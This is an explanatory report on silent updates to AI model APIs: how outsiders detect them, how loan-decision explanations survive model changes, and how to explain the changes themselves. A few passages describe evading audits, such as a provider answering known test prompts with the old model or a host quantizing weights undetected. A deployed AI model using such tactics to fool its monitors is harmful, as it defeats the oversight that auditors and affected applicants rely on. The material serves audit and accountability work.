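Providers offer two kinds of model name. A snapshot identifier refers to one fixed version, while an alias can be pointed to a new version by the provider at any time. Aliases let developers get improvements without editing their software, but they make past decisions harder to investigate.

DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten releases under the alias "deepseek-chat" in under nineteen months, from V2-0517 on 17 May 2024 to V3.2 on 1 December 2025. Two came a week apart. A lender that refused an applicant in late August 2025 and investigated in October would have queried a model two releases newer than the one that made the decision. In April 2026, DeepSeek pointed the alias to V4-Flash and announced that it would retire the name in July. It later changed the models behind two newer aliases, pointing "deepseek-v4-flash" to V4.1 Flash in September and upgrading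 "deepseek-flash" in October.

DeepSeek announced all these changes, but a lender would have had to read the change log to notice them, because the lender's software would have kept working without edits.

A date in a model's name often indicates a snapshot, but Anthropic's snapshot identifiers have had no date since the Claude 4.6 generation, so only the documentation distinguishes them from aliases. A snapshot may also fix the weights without fixing the rest of the system. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on the two services.

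OpenAI's API has offered a more detailed identifier, a field called "system_fingerprint" that is supposed to show which configuration produced each reply. Ristea and Mavroudis tested it on six model names between March and May 2026, sending the same prompt with the same settings and collecting 69,600 values. Among the dated snapshots, gpt-4o-2024-05-13 had the fewest distinct values, with 37, while the alias gpt-4.1 had 223. No single value accounted for more than 19% of the replies under any name.

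The field therefore does little to identify a particular version. But the results don't show that the models' behaviour changed as often as the field's value did, because OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the field covers, and a different value may reflect only different hardware. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and omits it from its newer Responses API.

### What providers disclose

The Silent Updates Scorecard, published by Abraham and Bucknall in August 2026, measures how much outsiders can learn about model changes. It scores nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on 29 questions, using public documentation, terms of service and ordinary API access. It also covers seven hosts, which are services that run models from several developers.

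| What an outsider can find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| A documented way to select one fixed version | 5 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to verify that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |

Most of these companies test their models for safety and publish the results, but outsiders can't connect the results to the system they are using. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, calls the tested models gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. The API offers names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report does not specify which of these versions OpenAI tested.

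Anthropic earned the partial credit for naming the snapshot. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says it tested the final released version, although some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest among several internal versions. A customer who requests that snapshot must still trust Anthropic that the reply came from the tested weights, system prompt and classifiers.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported each score and whether similar evidence had received similar scores, but did not score the providers independently. The paper therefore can't report how often two raters would agree, which matters most for close calls such as Anthropic's. The zero in the last row is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall specifically searched for counterexamples. That zero describes what outsiders can verify and does not imply that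 any provider served a different system from the one it tested.

Contracts may also limit the tests outsiders can run. Abraham and Bucknall judged that only three of the nine providers permit benchmarking. Cohere explicitly prohibits it, and five others restrict the use of their models for competing products, which could be read to cover benchmarking. A lender that checks its own supplier's model for changes is not obviously benchmarking or building a competing product, but it would be safer with written permission. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for testing in the public interest and specific triggers that would require a provider to disclose a change.

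### Tying a name to its contents

Among the companies in the study, Replicate, which hosts models, offers the strongest link between a name and a version. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short string calculated from the deployed files. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, so an updated model can't keep the old identifier. Replicate also keeps earlier versions available, so an auditor who records the hash with her results can query the same version months later. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that technical limits don't explain why other companies fail to provide such a link.

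A customer who can't download the files can't calculate the hash herself, so she still has to trust the host to run the version she requested. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest attestation as a solution. The provider would run the model in a protected area of the hardware, which would sign each reply together with a record of the weights and configuration. Any change to the configuration would alter the record.

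Attestation would cover deliberate deception as well as routine updates, as long as the provider did not control the whole attestation system. But it requires the provider's cooperation and, according to Ristea and Mavroudis, key-management infrastructure that AI services do not yet have. Zero-knowledge proofs are another option, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one such system takes several minutes per proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters.

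### Tracking log-probabilities

Without any of these guarantees, outsiders can look for changes in the model's replies. Where the API returns log-probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues found that one token of output per request is enough. Their method has six steps:

1. Send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat the request several times, because identical requests return slightly different values.
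3. Later, collect a second set of replies of the same size.
4. Average each token's log-probability within each set. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
5. Calculate the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
6. Use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain a difference of that size.

The fifth step uses the formula

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

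where n is the number of tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the first and second sets. Suppose three tokens have averages of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the first set, and −0.56, −1.08 and −3.12 in the second. The differences are 0.06, 0.12 and 0.12, so S = 0.10.

For the permutation test, the outsider mixes all the replies together, divides them at random into two new sets, and calculates S again. She repeats this many times. If the model has not changed, the original division is no different from a random one, so its S should not be unusually large. If only 4 of 1,000 random divisions give an S of 0.10 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and she has good evidence of a change.

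A one-letter prompt such as "x" can reveal a change in how a model assesses loans, because further training or quantization typically alters weights throughout the network, which affects replies to unrelated prompts too. When Chauvin and colleagues tried prompts of up to 33 tokens, the longest did only about 1% better than "x".

Researchers tested log-probability tracking against two alternatives on five open models with up to eight billion parameters. They made 58 variants of each model by training it further, removing some of its weights or adding random noise to the weights. One alternative gives the model 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and compares its accuracy before and after a possible change. The other, Model Equality Testing, compares the text of longer replies to 25 prompts.

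| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so either may be more accurate overall, but tracking costs over 2,000 times less.

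Tracking was also more sensitive to small changes. It could detect the removal of one weight in 1,024, whereas one in 16 had to be removed for the algebra questions to detect a change, and half for Model Equality Testing. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less than full fine-tuning does.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. At the usual 5% significance level, hourly tests would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint in a year, even if nothing changed.

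They therefore used a stricter rule. For each endpoint, they compared one day's 24 replies with the previous day's and reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the shift of 0.10 in the example above would not count. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead handles repeated testing with e-values, statistics that let the tester accumulate evidence and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate.

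The monitoring found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This is partly because most of the monitored endpoints served open-weight models, but the rate of suspected changes also differed between providers. OpenAI's and xAI's own endpoints had one suspected change in a combined 9.7 years of observation. The other eight providers, which mostly served open-weight models, had 36 in 33.1 years, or roughly one per endpoint per year.

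Anyone who explains a hosted open-weight model by studying a downloaded copy may be studying a model that behaves differently from the one that made the decision. The developer's published weights don't change, but the host chooses the precision, the software and sometimes the version it runs.

The count of 37 could be too high, because Chauvin and colleagues had no record of actual changes to check it against, and two of the suspected changes also appeared on paid versions of the same free endpoints. It could also be too low, because the strict rule will have missed many small changes. The result for OpenAI is reassuring about large shifts in the tracked API models, but it doesn't cover ChatGPT or small updates.

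### When the API returns only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) presents B3IT, a method for detecting model changes through APIs that return no log-probabilities. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are practically tied as the most likely reply.

To see why ties are useful, take a prompt with only two possible replies. If the first reply's logit exceeds the second's by d, then at temperature T the model gives the first reply with probability

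P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)).

When two replies are exactly tied, d is zero and P is 0.5 at any temperature. If an update raises d to just 0.01, then at a temperature of 0.001, P becomes 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or more than 0.9999, and the model almost never gives the second reply. An outsider wouldn't notice the same increase from 1 to 1.01, because the model would give the first reply almost every time both before and after the update.

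The paper proves a general version of this result. As the temperature approaches zero, small changes become almost undetectable on ordinary prompts, but nearly all of them become easy to detect on border inputs. Rounding and small variations between runs make exact ties common enough to find, although in theory they should be extremely rare.

The outsider first sends many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keeps those that produce more than one reply. She then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to measure how often each reply occurs. For each later check, she sends each of the five prompts three times and measures how far the proportions have moved. If a prompt has two equally likely replies, all three replies will match by chance a quarter of the time, so a match on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. With five such prompts, matches on all five will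 occur by chance only about once in 1,000 checks (1/4⁵).

On nine open models, B3IT detected changes with an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative reached 0.61 for the same money and 0.88 for $67. B3IT costs more than log-probability tracking, but it makes frequent monitoring affordable for many endpoints that tracking can't cover.

The researchers also looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. The public change log of Together AI, a host, confirms one: on 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with seven billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Because this was a complete replacement, it is weak evidence that B3IT can catch subtle updates outside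 the laboratory.

The B3IT trials included only cheap endpoints. The method works best at temperatures near zero, which Claude 4.7 and later models don't accept. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning text, because the first output token was then invisible.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only short text replies. The test is for customers who buy access through a reseller and want to know whether they are getting the model they paid for. The customer repeatedly asks the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the customer can compare the choices made by the reseller's model with those from a trusted source.

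The test detected most substitutions among 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, using five questions and 250 requests, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048. A lender could adapt it by storing a model's choices and repeating the questions each month. This should reveal a switch to a different model, but the results don't cover minor updates to the same model.

For open-weight models, an outsider can also check whether a host is serving the published version. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each of 100 prompts once to the host and 100 times to a local copy of the model. The test scores every reply by how predictable its words are to the local copy, then ranks the host's reply to each prompt among the local ones. If the two models are the same, the host's reply is equally likely to fall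 anywhere in the ranking. The test detected altered system prompts reliably but mostly missed quantization to eight bits per weight, so a host could round the weights this much with little risk of discovery.

### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm shows that the replies have changed, but not why. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a substituted model from a change in retrieval, tools or other parts of the service. The pattern of changes sometimes suggests a cause. On one endpoint, the returned tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

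To learn why a change happened, an outsider has to ask the provider. When Chauvin and colleagues asked, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Sometimes the provider doesn't know about the change. In 2025, infrastructure faults degraded Claude's replies and went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

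A system can change without triggering an alarm. A new document in the retrieval database may affect loan applications without affecting the reply to "x", and a change that only shortens long answers may leave the first token unchanged. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and answer them with the old model. To make this harder, Ristea and Mavroudis recommend combining public prompts, which anyone can use to repeat the test, with private ones that the tester replaces from time to time.

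An outsider can't tell from an alarm alone whether the change matters. In one of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, a rival test flagged a hosted Mistral model every time because the host left out the space at the start of each reply. When they restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. The missing space would not affect a loan decision, but a small shift in the model's probabilities could. If a model approves an application with a probability of 0.52, the log-odds of approval are only 0.08, so a shift of −0.1 makes refusal more likely. To find out whether an update has such effects, a lender has to resubmit real applications whose earlier results it has kept.

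*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that deployers treat these updates like updates to other software dependencies, which they normally test before adopting. The lender can keep using the old version while it tests the new one if it uses a snapshot, but with an alias the new version may already be deciding applications by the time the lender tests it.

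## Does an explanation still hold after the model is updated?

A refused applicant may need months to follow the advice in her explanation, and the lender may update its model in the meantime. The lender in the earlier example told an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 that an income of 40 or a debt of 5 would have led to approval. Suppose the lender then retrains its model, and the new rule subtracts 2.5 times debt from income instead of twice debt, while the threshold stays at 20.

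| What the applicant did | Income | Debt | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised her income to 40 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Cut her debt to 5 | 30 | 5 | 20 | 17.5 |
| Cut her debt to 3 | 30 | 3 | 24 | 22.5 |

The lender would now refuse her in the first two cases, although she did what it suggested. Advice to cut her debt to 3 would have worked under both rules.

The failed advice asked for the smallest change that would win approval. Such advice puts the applicant on the threshold, where any increase in the weight on debt leads to a refusal. With a debt of 3, the applicant has a margin and is approved as long as the weight on debt is no more than 3.33.

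Much smaller updates can also invalidate advice. Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, trained a model on German credit data with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. They then retrained it without one record. For two standard methods of finding counterfactuals, about 27% of the suggested changes no longer led to approval.

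### Robust to which future models?

The robustness of a counterfactual x′ is the probability that it stays valid over a stated set of future models. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, write this as

R(x′) = Pr[f(x′) = approve], with f drawn from Q,

where Q is a distribution over the models that might replace the present one. Suppose the lender expects its next weight on debt to be 1.8, 2, 2.2, 2.5 or 3, all equally likely. For an applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 5 wins approval under two of the five rules, so its robustness is 0.4. A debt of 4 has a robustness of 0.8, and a debt of 3 has a robustness of 1. If the lender adds a sixth possibility, a weight of 4 after a recession, the robustness of a debt of 3 falls to 0.83. The number means little unless the lender also states which updates it considered.

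### Three ways to find robust advice

One approach assumes that no weight will move by more than a set amount. In *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) replace each weight with an interval and check whether any combination of values could lead to a refusal. If none could, the advice holds for every model within the bounds. Suppose each weight in the lender's original rule may move by 0.05. The worst case for an income of 30 and a debt of 3 is 0.95 × 30 − 2.05 × 3 = 22.35, so the advice passes. For a debt of 5, the worst case is 18.25, so the advice fails.

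This guarantee depends on choosing a realistic bound. The lender's update moved the weight on debt by 0.5. If every weight may move that far, the worst case includes a rule that counts only half of income, under which an applicant with an income of 30 would fail even with no debt. Yet advice to cut debt to 3 still worked after the actual update.

Dutta and colleagues' method, RobX, looks instead at how the current model treats similar applicants. It samples points around a proposed counterfactual, runs the model on each, and calculates

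stability = average score − standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose a model gives scores between 0 and 1 and approves anyone above 0.5. If four neighbours of one counterfactual score 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, its stability (the mean score minus the standard deviation) is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If the neighbours of another score 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, its stability is about 0.7 − 0.07 = 0.63, so the second counterfactual is the safer choice. When a counterfactual's stability falls below a chosen threshold, RobX moves it step by step towards a real applicant whom the model approves and whose stability meets the threshold.

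*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) presents a third method, BetaRCE, which retrains the model many times, for example with resampled data or different random starting weights, and counts how many versions approve the counterfactual. It then uses Bayesian statistics to turn this count into a lower bound on the probability that the advice will survive retraining. With 32 models and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.94 if all of them approve the counterfactual and about 0.88 if one rejects it. A lender that wants a bound of 0.9 therefore needs advice that all 32 approve. The lender can use the same 32 models for every applicant, but the bound applies only to the kinds of retraining used to produce them. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026)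 also relies on agreement among sampled models, and lets the user adjust the required level of agreement without further training.

The choice of method also depends on access to the model. The interval method requires the model's weights, and BetaRCE requires retraining the model, so a bank that rents a sealed model can't use either without the vendor's help. In their survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024), Jiang, Leofante and colleagues classify RobX as needing only the model's predictions. To run RobX, the bank could probably use data on its own approved applicants in place of the training data, but checking a single counterfactual may take 1,000 queries to the model.

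### A guarantee and its limits

Bounds on weights can be a poor guide to behaviour, because two neural networks with very different weights may give nearly the same outputs. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues therefore describe updates by their effect on scores in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023). Their "naturally-occurring" model change has three properties. The new score at each point, averaged over the possible updates, equals the old one. The score never changes faster than a fixed rate as the input changes. For applicants who resemble those in the training data, the score varies little from one possible update to another.

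For a counterfactual x, they sample k points xᵢ around it with standard deviation σ and calculate its stability from the old model m:

R = (1/k) Σ [m(xᵢ) − γ‖x − xᵢ‖].

Here γ is the fastest rate at which any updated model's score can change. If γₘ is that rate for the old model, the score M(x) from the new model satisfies

Pr(M(x) ≥ R − ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−kε² / (8(γ + γₘ)²σ²)).

With 1,000 points, σ = 0.1, both rates equal to 1, and ε = 0.05, the exponent is −2.5/0.32 ≈ −7.8, so the inequality fails at most 0.04% of the time. A counterfactual with a stability of 0.6 will almost certainly have a new score of at least 0.55, which is enough for approval.

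Much of this certainty comes from a further assumption that the update shifts the average score around the counterfactual by less than ε/2, here 0.025. An update like the lender's, which lowers the scores of everyone with debt, could easily violate this assumption. The rates are also usually unknown, so in their experiments Hamman and colleagues replace γ‖x − xᵢ‖ with the difference between the old model's scores at x and xᵢ. The theorem doesn't cover this version, but it still worked well in practice. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, 38.8% of the closest counterfactuals survived retraining from new starting weights, compared with 98.2% after the researchers increased their stability. The average change the advice required rose from 0.40 to 1.02.

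Hamman and colleagues also prove that, for any counterfactual, someone can design a model that behaves almost identically everywhere else but reverses the decision at that point. The lender could keep its old rule and add an exception that refuses anyone with an income of 30 and a debt of 3. A contract can protect an applicant from a lender that does this, but no calculation on the old model can.

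### The same advice under eight kinds of change

Researchers had usually tested each method on the kind of update it was designed for, so their results were hard to compare. In September 2026, Kostrzewa and Zięba tested six robust methods and two standard ones on the same updates. They trained five small neural networks on each of four tabular datasets, which covered breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and HELOC credit. For each network, they made 25 altered versions for each of eight kinds of change, then checked how often the methods' advice remained valid. Some kinds of change altered far more of the model's predictions than others.

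| Change to the model | Predictions altered |
|---|---|
| Retraining on resampled data (bootstrap) | 4.92% |
| Different architecture | 4.69% |
| New random starting weights | 4.57% |
| Some training labels reversed | 3.69% |
| Different training settings | 3.10% |
| Training data added | 2.18% |
| Training data removed | 1.87% |
| Small bounded shifts in the weights | 0.95% |

Guarantees based on bounded shifts cover the mildest kind of change. APΔS is a method that samples such shifts at random. On the breast cancer data, for example, 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid under bounded shifts, but only 11% did after the model was retrained from new starting weights.

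The next table gives the average robustness over all eight kinds of change for two of the datasets. The last column measures how much people would have to change to follow the advice, relative to how much each feature typically varies.

| Method | Robustness, breast cancer | Robustness, HELOC | Size of change, HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change (standard) | 67.8% | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| Nearest approved case (standard) | 94.8% | 83.1% | 0.858 |
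| APΔS | 58.5% | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| RBR | 77.1% | 66.8% | 0.487 |
| ROAR | 94.9% | 92.7% | 0.477 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RNCE (interval method) | 98.5% | 99.2% | 0.948 |
| RobX, balanced | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.367 |

RobX did best, with at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals remaining valid for every combination of dataset and model change. But on HELOC, its counterfactuals required input changes two to three times as large as those from the standard method, which looks for the smallest change. Its success also depends on its settings. When Stępka and colleagues ran RobX on HELOC with a stability threshold of 0.5, only 81.4% of its counterfactuals remained valid after bootstrap retraining. Kostrzewa and Zięba used thresholds of at least 0.74.

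Robustness does not always require larger changes. On HELOC, APΔS was much more robust than the smallest-change method, with smaller changes. It probably did better on HELOC than on breast cancer because its bound was about six times as wide. Kostrzewa and Zięba set the bound from a brief round of extra training, and the larger HELOC dataset allowed more training steps. Before relying on a bound like this, a lender should compare it with its own past model updates.

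Robustness scores can also leave out advice that never worked. On the wine data, only 72.8% of ROAR's counterfactuals were valid for the original model. Of those, 93.1% stayed valid after the change, so 67.8% of requests produced a counterfactual that worked both before and after it.

These percentages come from networks with two layers of 32 units, which made yes-or-no predictions from numeric features. The benchmark didn't test language models, or whether people could carry out the advice. It also didn't include a deliberate change of policy or a recession, so a survival rate of 99% is weak evidence of how advice would fare in either.

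Robust advice is also a less precise explanation. If the lender tells the applicant only to cut her debt to 3, she won't learn that 5 would have been enough when it refused her. The lender can give her both numbers, with 5 explaining the past decision and 3 as a safer target for her next application.

### When people follow the advice

Some updates happen because people followed the advice. Suppose many refused applicants lower their recorded debt to 5 by moving some of it to relatives. More people with a recorded debt of 5 then default, so the retrained model requires a lower debt. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) calls advice performatively valid if people who follow it still get the desired decision from a model fitted to the data their actions have changed. Advice that actually makes people safer borrowers should be more likely to pass this test.

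Advice can also become invalid while an applicant is still following it. A degree takes years, for example, and *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) finds that the validity of such advice is highly sensitive to trends in the underlying data. Recalculating the advice along the way may not help, because the requirements may have changed again by the time the applicant meets them. A lender should therefore state how long it expects its advice to hold and avoid suggesting changes that would take longer.

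### Attributions can change when decisions do not

The lender's update also changes the feature attributions. Under the old rule, income and debt each took 10 points off the applicant's score. Under the new rule, she scores 5, while the reference applicant, who has an income of 40 and a debt of 5, scores 27.5. Income accounts for 10 points of this 22.5-point gap and debt for 12.5. The lender refuses her under both rules, but debt is now the main reason.

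The old attribution is still correct for the old decision. But the lender can't add a safety margin to an attribution, as it can to advice, because changing its numbers would misrepresent what drove the decision.

A March 2026 study by Thackshanaramana suggests how often reasons might change while decisions stay the same. It covered 24 datasets, using four models based on decision trees and one logistic regression, a simple linear model, for each. For cases on which all five models agreed, it compared the SHAP feature rankings from each pair of models. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rankings had a correlation below 0.5, which the study counts as substantial disagreement. At least one of the top three features differed in 76.8% of comparisons. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom both models rated high-risk, XGBoost relied most on prior convictions and logistic regression on age.

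The study compared different models rather than successive versions of one model, so its results apply to updates only by inference. They suggest that the type of model matters. In a smaller comparison, the rate of substantial disagreement was 6.7% between two linear models, 10.0% between two tree-based models, 34.4% between two neural networks, and 40–49% between models of different types. A lender that replaces a linear model with a tree-based one, or retrains a neural network, should therefore expect many of its stated reasons to change even where its decisions don't.

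In another of the study's tests, two XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds gave identical rankings. This is weak evidence that retraining is harmless, because XGBoost's default settings involve almost no randomness and the two models were probably the same. The difference between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement also depended on the explanation method, and was less than a third as large with LIME as with SHAP.

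A lender that trains several candidate models before choosing one can use them to check how stable its reasons are. Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the correlations between the rankings produced by models that agree on a case. A fifth model gave a similar explanation 89.2% of the time when the average among four models was above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana chose these cut-offs using the same data, so a lender would need to test them on its own cases before deciding which reasons to mark as tentative.

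### Who should bear the cost when advice expires?

If the lender refuses an applicant who has followed its advice, she alone bears the consequences of the update. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender could use the same version of the model for her next application, or agree by contract to approve her if she meets the stated terms within a set period. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes their proposal as an argument that the law should make lenders honour such advice however the model changes, but Wachter and colleagues say only that companies could agree to do so.

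Dutta and colleagues object that keeping a record of past advice would take a lot of storage, and that the lender might unfairly approve one applicant and refuse another with nearly identical finances. Storage seems a minor difficulty, since the lender needs only a few numbers for each refusal. The unequal treatment is real, but there is a reason for it, since only one applicant relied on the lender's advice, perhaps at considerable cost.

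A stronger objection is that the economy may change. Ferrario and Loi (2020) argue in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* that a bank that honoured all its past advice in a sudden downturn would make many overly risky loans and might collapse. They propose that lenders attach an expiry date to the commitment or state in advance what conditions would end it, such as a public economic index falling below a certain level. Independent auditors could check conditions that depend on confidential data. The lender could also state the probability that it will honour the advice, such as 90% in normal conditions and 70% in a specified downturn.

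Ferrario and Loi also suggest adding past counterfactuals to the training data, labelled as approvals, so that the new model learns to approve most of them. This is simple, but it treats hypothetical people as creditworthy when nobody knows whether they would repay. Approving applicants under a separate rule would keep those guesses out of the model.

There is a stronger case for the lender bearing the cost of ordinary retraining, because it decides when to update and can measure the effect beforehand. It can run all its unexpired advice through the new model and count the refusals. If 200 people followed advice like that in the HELOC benchmark, a typical model change would lead to about 96 refusals if the advice came from the smallest-change method, but only about two if it came from the interval method. Honouring robust advice would therefore cost the lender little. But the lender would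 then have a reason to ask applicants for more than necessary, so it should also have to disclose the smallest change that would have won approval at the time.

A bank that rents a sealed model can keep such promises without the vendor's help. It stores each offer with its terms and expiry date, and checks for a current offer before acting on the model's refusal. An applicant who cut her debt to 5 as advised would get her loan even if the vendor had changed the model without telling the bank. A new applicant with the same income and debt would still be refused. If he had been approved a year earlier, the bank would have to explain what had changed.

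## How can the change itself be explained?

Suppose an applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 5. The lender would have approved him under its old rule but refuses him under the new one, which subtracts 2.5 times debt instead of twice debt. To explain the difference, the lender calculates feature attributions under both rules, using the earlier reference applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 5.

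| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant's score | 30 | 27.5 |
| This applicant's score | 20 | 17.5 |
| Attributed to income | −10 | −10 |
| Attributed to debt | 0 | 0 |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse |

The two explanations are correct and identical. The update changed only the weight on debt, which it increased, but both explanations give debt zero because the applicant owes as much as the reference applicant. A reference applicant with no debt would have revealed the change, but the lender would have had to choose that baseline with the update in mind.

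*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) introduced the term "update opacity" for cases where experts can't explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Ordinary post-hoc explanations don't remove this opacity, because each describes a single version. In one of Hatherley's examples, a doctor enters the same symptoms for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. She can't assume the later diagnosis is right, since an update can improve a model overall and still make it worse on some cases.

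Hatherley defends demanding more explanation from a model than from human experts, who also change their minds without explaining why. People can at least answer questions about their reasons, Hatherley argues, and one model can affect millions of decisions. The point about scale is stronger, because people's accounts of their own reasoning can be unreliable too.

### Comparing two versions

Hatherley's most direct remedy is a bi-factual explanation, which gives the reason two similar cases had different outcomes. Both cases are real, whereas a counterfactual compares a real case with an imagined one. The lender could tell the applicant that the model now deducts 2.5 points instead of 2 for each thousand of debt, and that this change lowered his score by 2.5 points in total, putting him below the threshold.

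The lender can easily explain the change when it can read both rules. For more complex models, *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (Artelt, Hinder and colleagues, 2021) proposes finding a counterfactual under each version and comparing the two. The paper applies this method to inputs that both versions classify correctly, since the reasons for the classification may still have changed.

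The original applicant, with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, shows how it works. Both rules refuse her. If distance is measured in a straight line, the smallest change that would win approval is

δ = (shortfall / ‖w‖²) × w,

where w contains the rule's weights, (1, −2) before the update and (1, −2.5) after it. Her shortfall is 10 points under the old rule and 15 under the new one.

| | Change in income | Change in debt |
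|---|---|---|
| Old rule | +2.00 | −4.00 |
| New rule | +2.07 | −5.17 |

The required change in income is almost the same, but she now has to cut her debt by over a thousand more, which suggests that the model now treats debt differently. Artelt and colleagues also prove that, for linear models, the angle between the two required changes equals the angle between the two sets of weights. In a complex model the angle varies from one input to another, so a reviewer can use it to find the applicants whose explanations changed most.

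Artelt and colleagues checked the method on house-price data that they had split by a pollution measure, so they knew what should change. After they refitted the model, that measure was essentially the only feature whose role in the counterfactuals changed. On German credit data, they trained a model on applicants aged 35 or under, then refitted it on all ages. Comparing the two versions revealed a few cases where asking for a larger loan would have turned a refusal into an approval. They considered this unacceptable and retrained the model with selected counterfactuals as extra training examples, which almost eliminated the problem. They did not test whether people find such comparisons helpful.

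Hatherley warns that a bi-factual explanation can be as unfaithful as any other post-hoc explanation, and that it gives busy people more to read. Producing one also requires access to both versions of the model. If a provider has already pointed an alias to a new model and retired the old one, a bank can compare the new model only with the old model's results that it has kept.

### What changed in a language model?

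An explainer with two snapshots of a language model can run the earlier deletion experiment on both. Suppose the log-odds of approving an application were 0.85 under the old snapshot, and the sentence about nine years in the same job contributed 1.25. Under the new snapshot, the log-odds are −0.15 and the sentence contributes 0.25. Both figures fell by 1.00, so the two snapshots would give the same result without that sentence. The lender can tell the applicant that the updated model gave her long employment less weight.

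For ten sentences, this takes 22 calls if the API returns log-probabilities. If it returns only text, taking 100 samples per version of the application requires 2,200 calls. Both attributions are then uncertain, so the fall of 1.00 has a margin of error of roughly 0.8 either way. The usual weaknesses of leave-one-out also apply.

A lender may also want to know how the update changed the model's behaviour in general. Researchers call the search for such differences model diffing. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a version that needs only API access:

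1. Send 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations to both models.
2. Have another language model list the differences between each pair of replies.
3. Group similar differences and summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables".
4. Check each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, recording how often it applies and how often it identifies the right model.

They applied this to two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. The share of replies with tables rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in a preview, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

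The method can also find rare changes. When Kempf and colleagues compared a small Qwen model with a copy trained on risky financial advice, one hypothesis was that the copy gave harmful advice. It applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, but identified the right model every time. But in another test, the method missed the main change. A Gemma model had learned to assume that its users were women, but the assumption never appeared in its replies to the general chat prompts. A lender should therefore use real loan applications as prompts, though even these won't reveal an assumption that doesn't affect the output.

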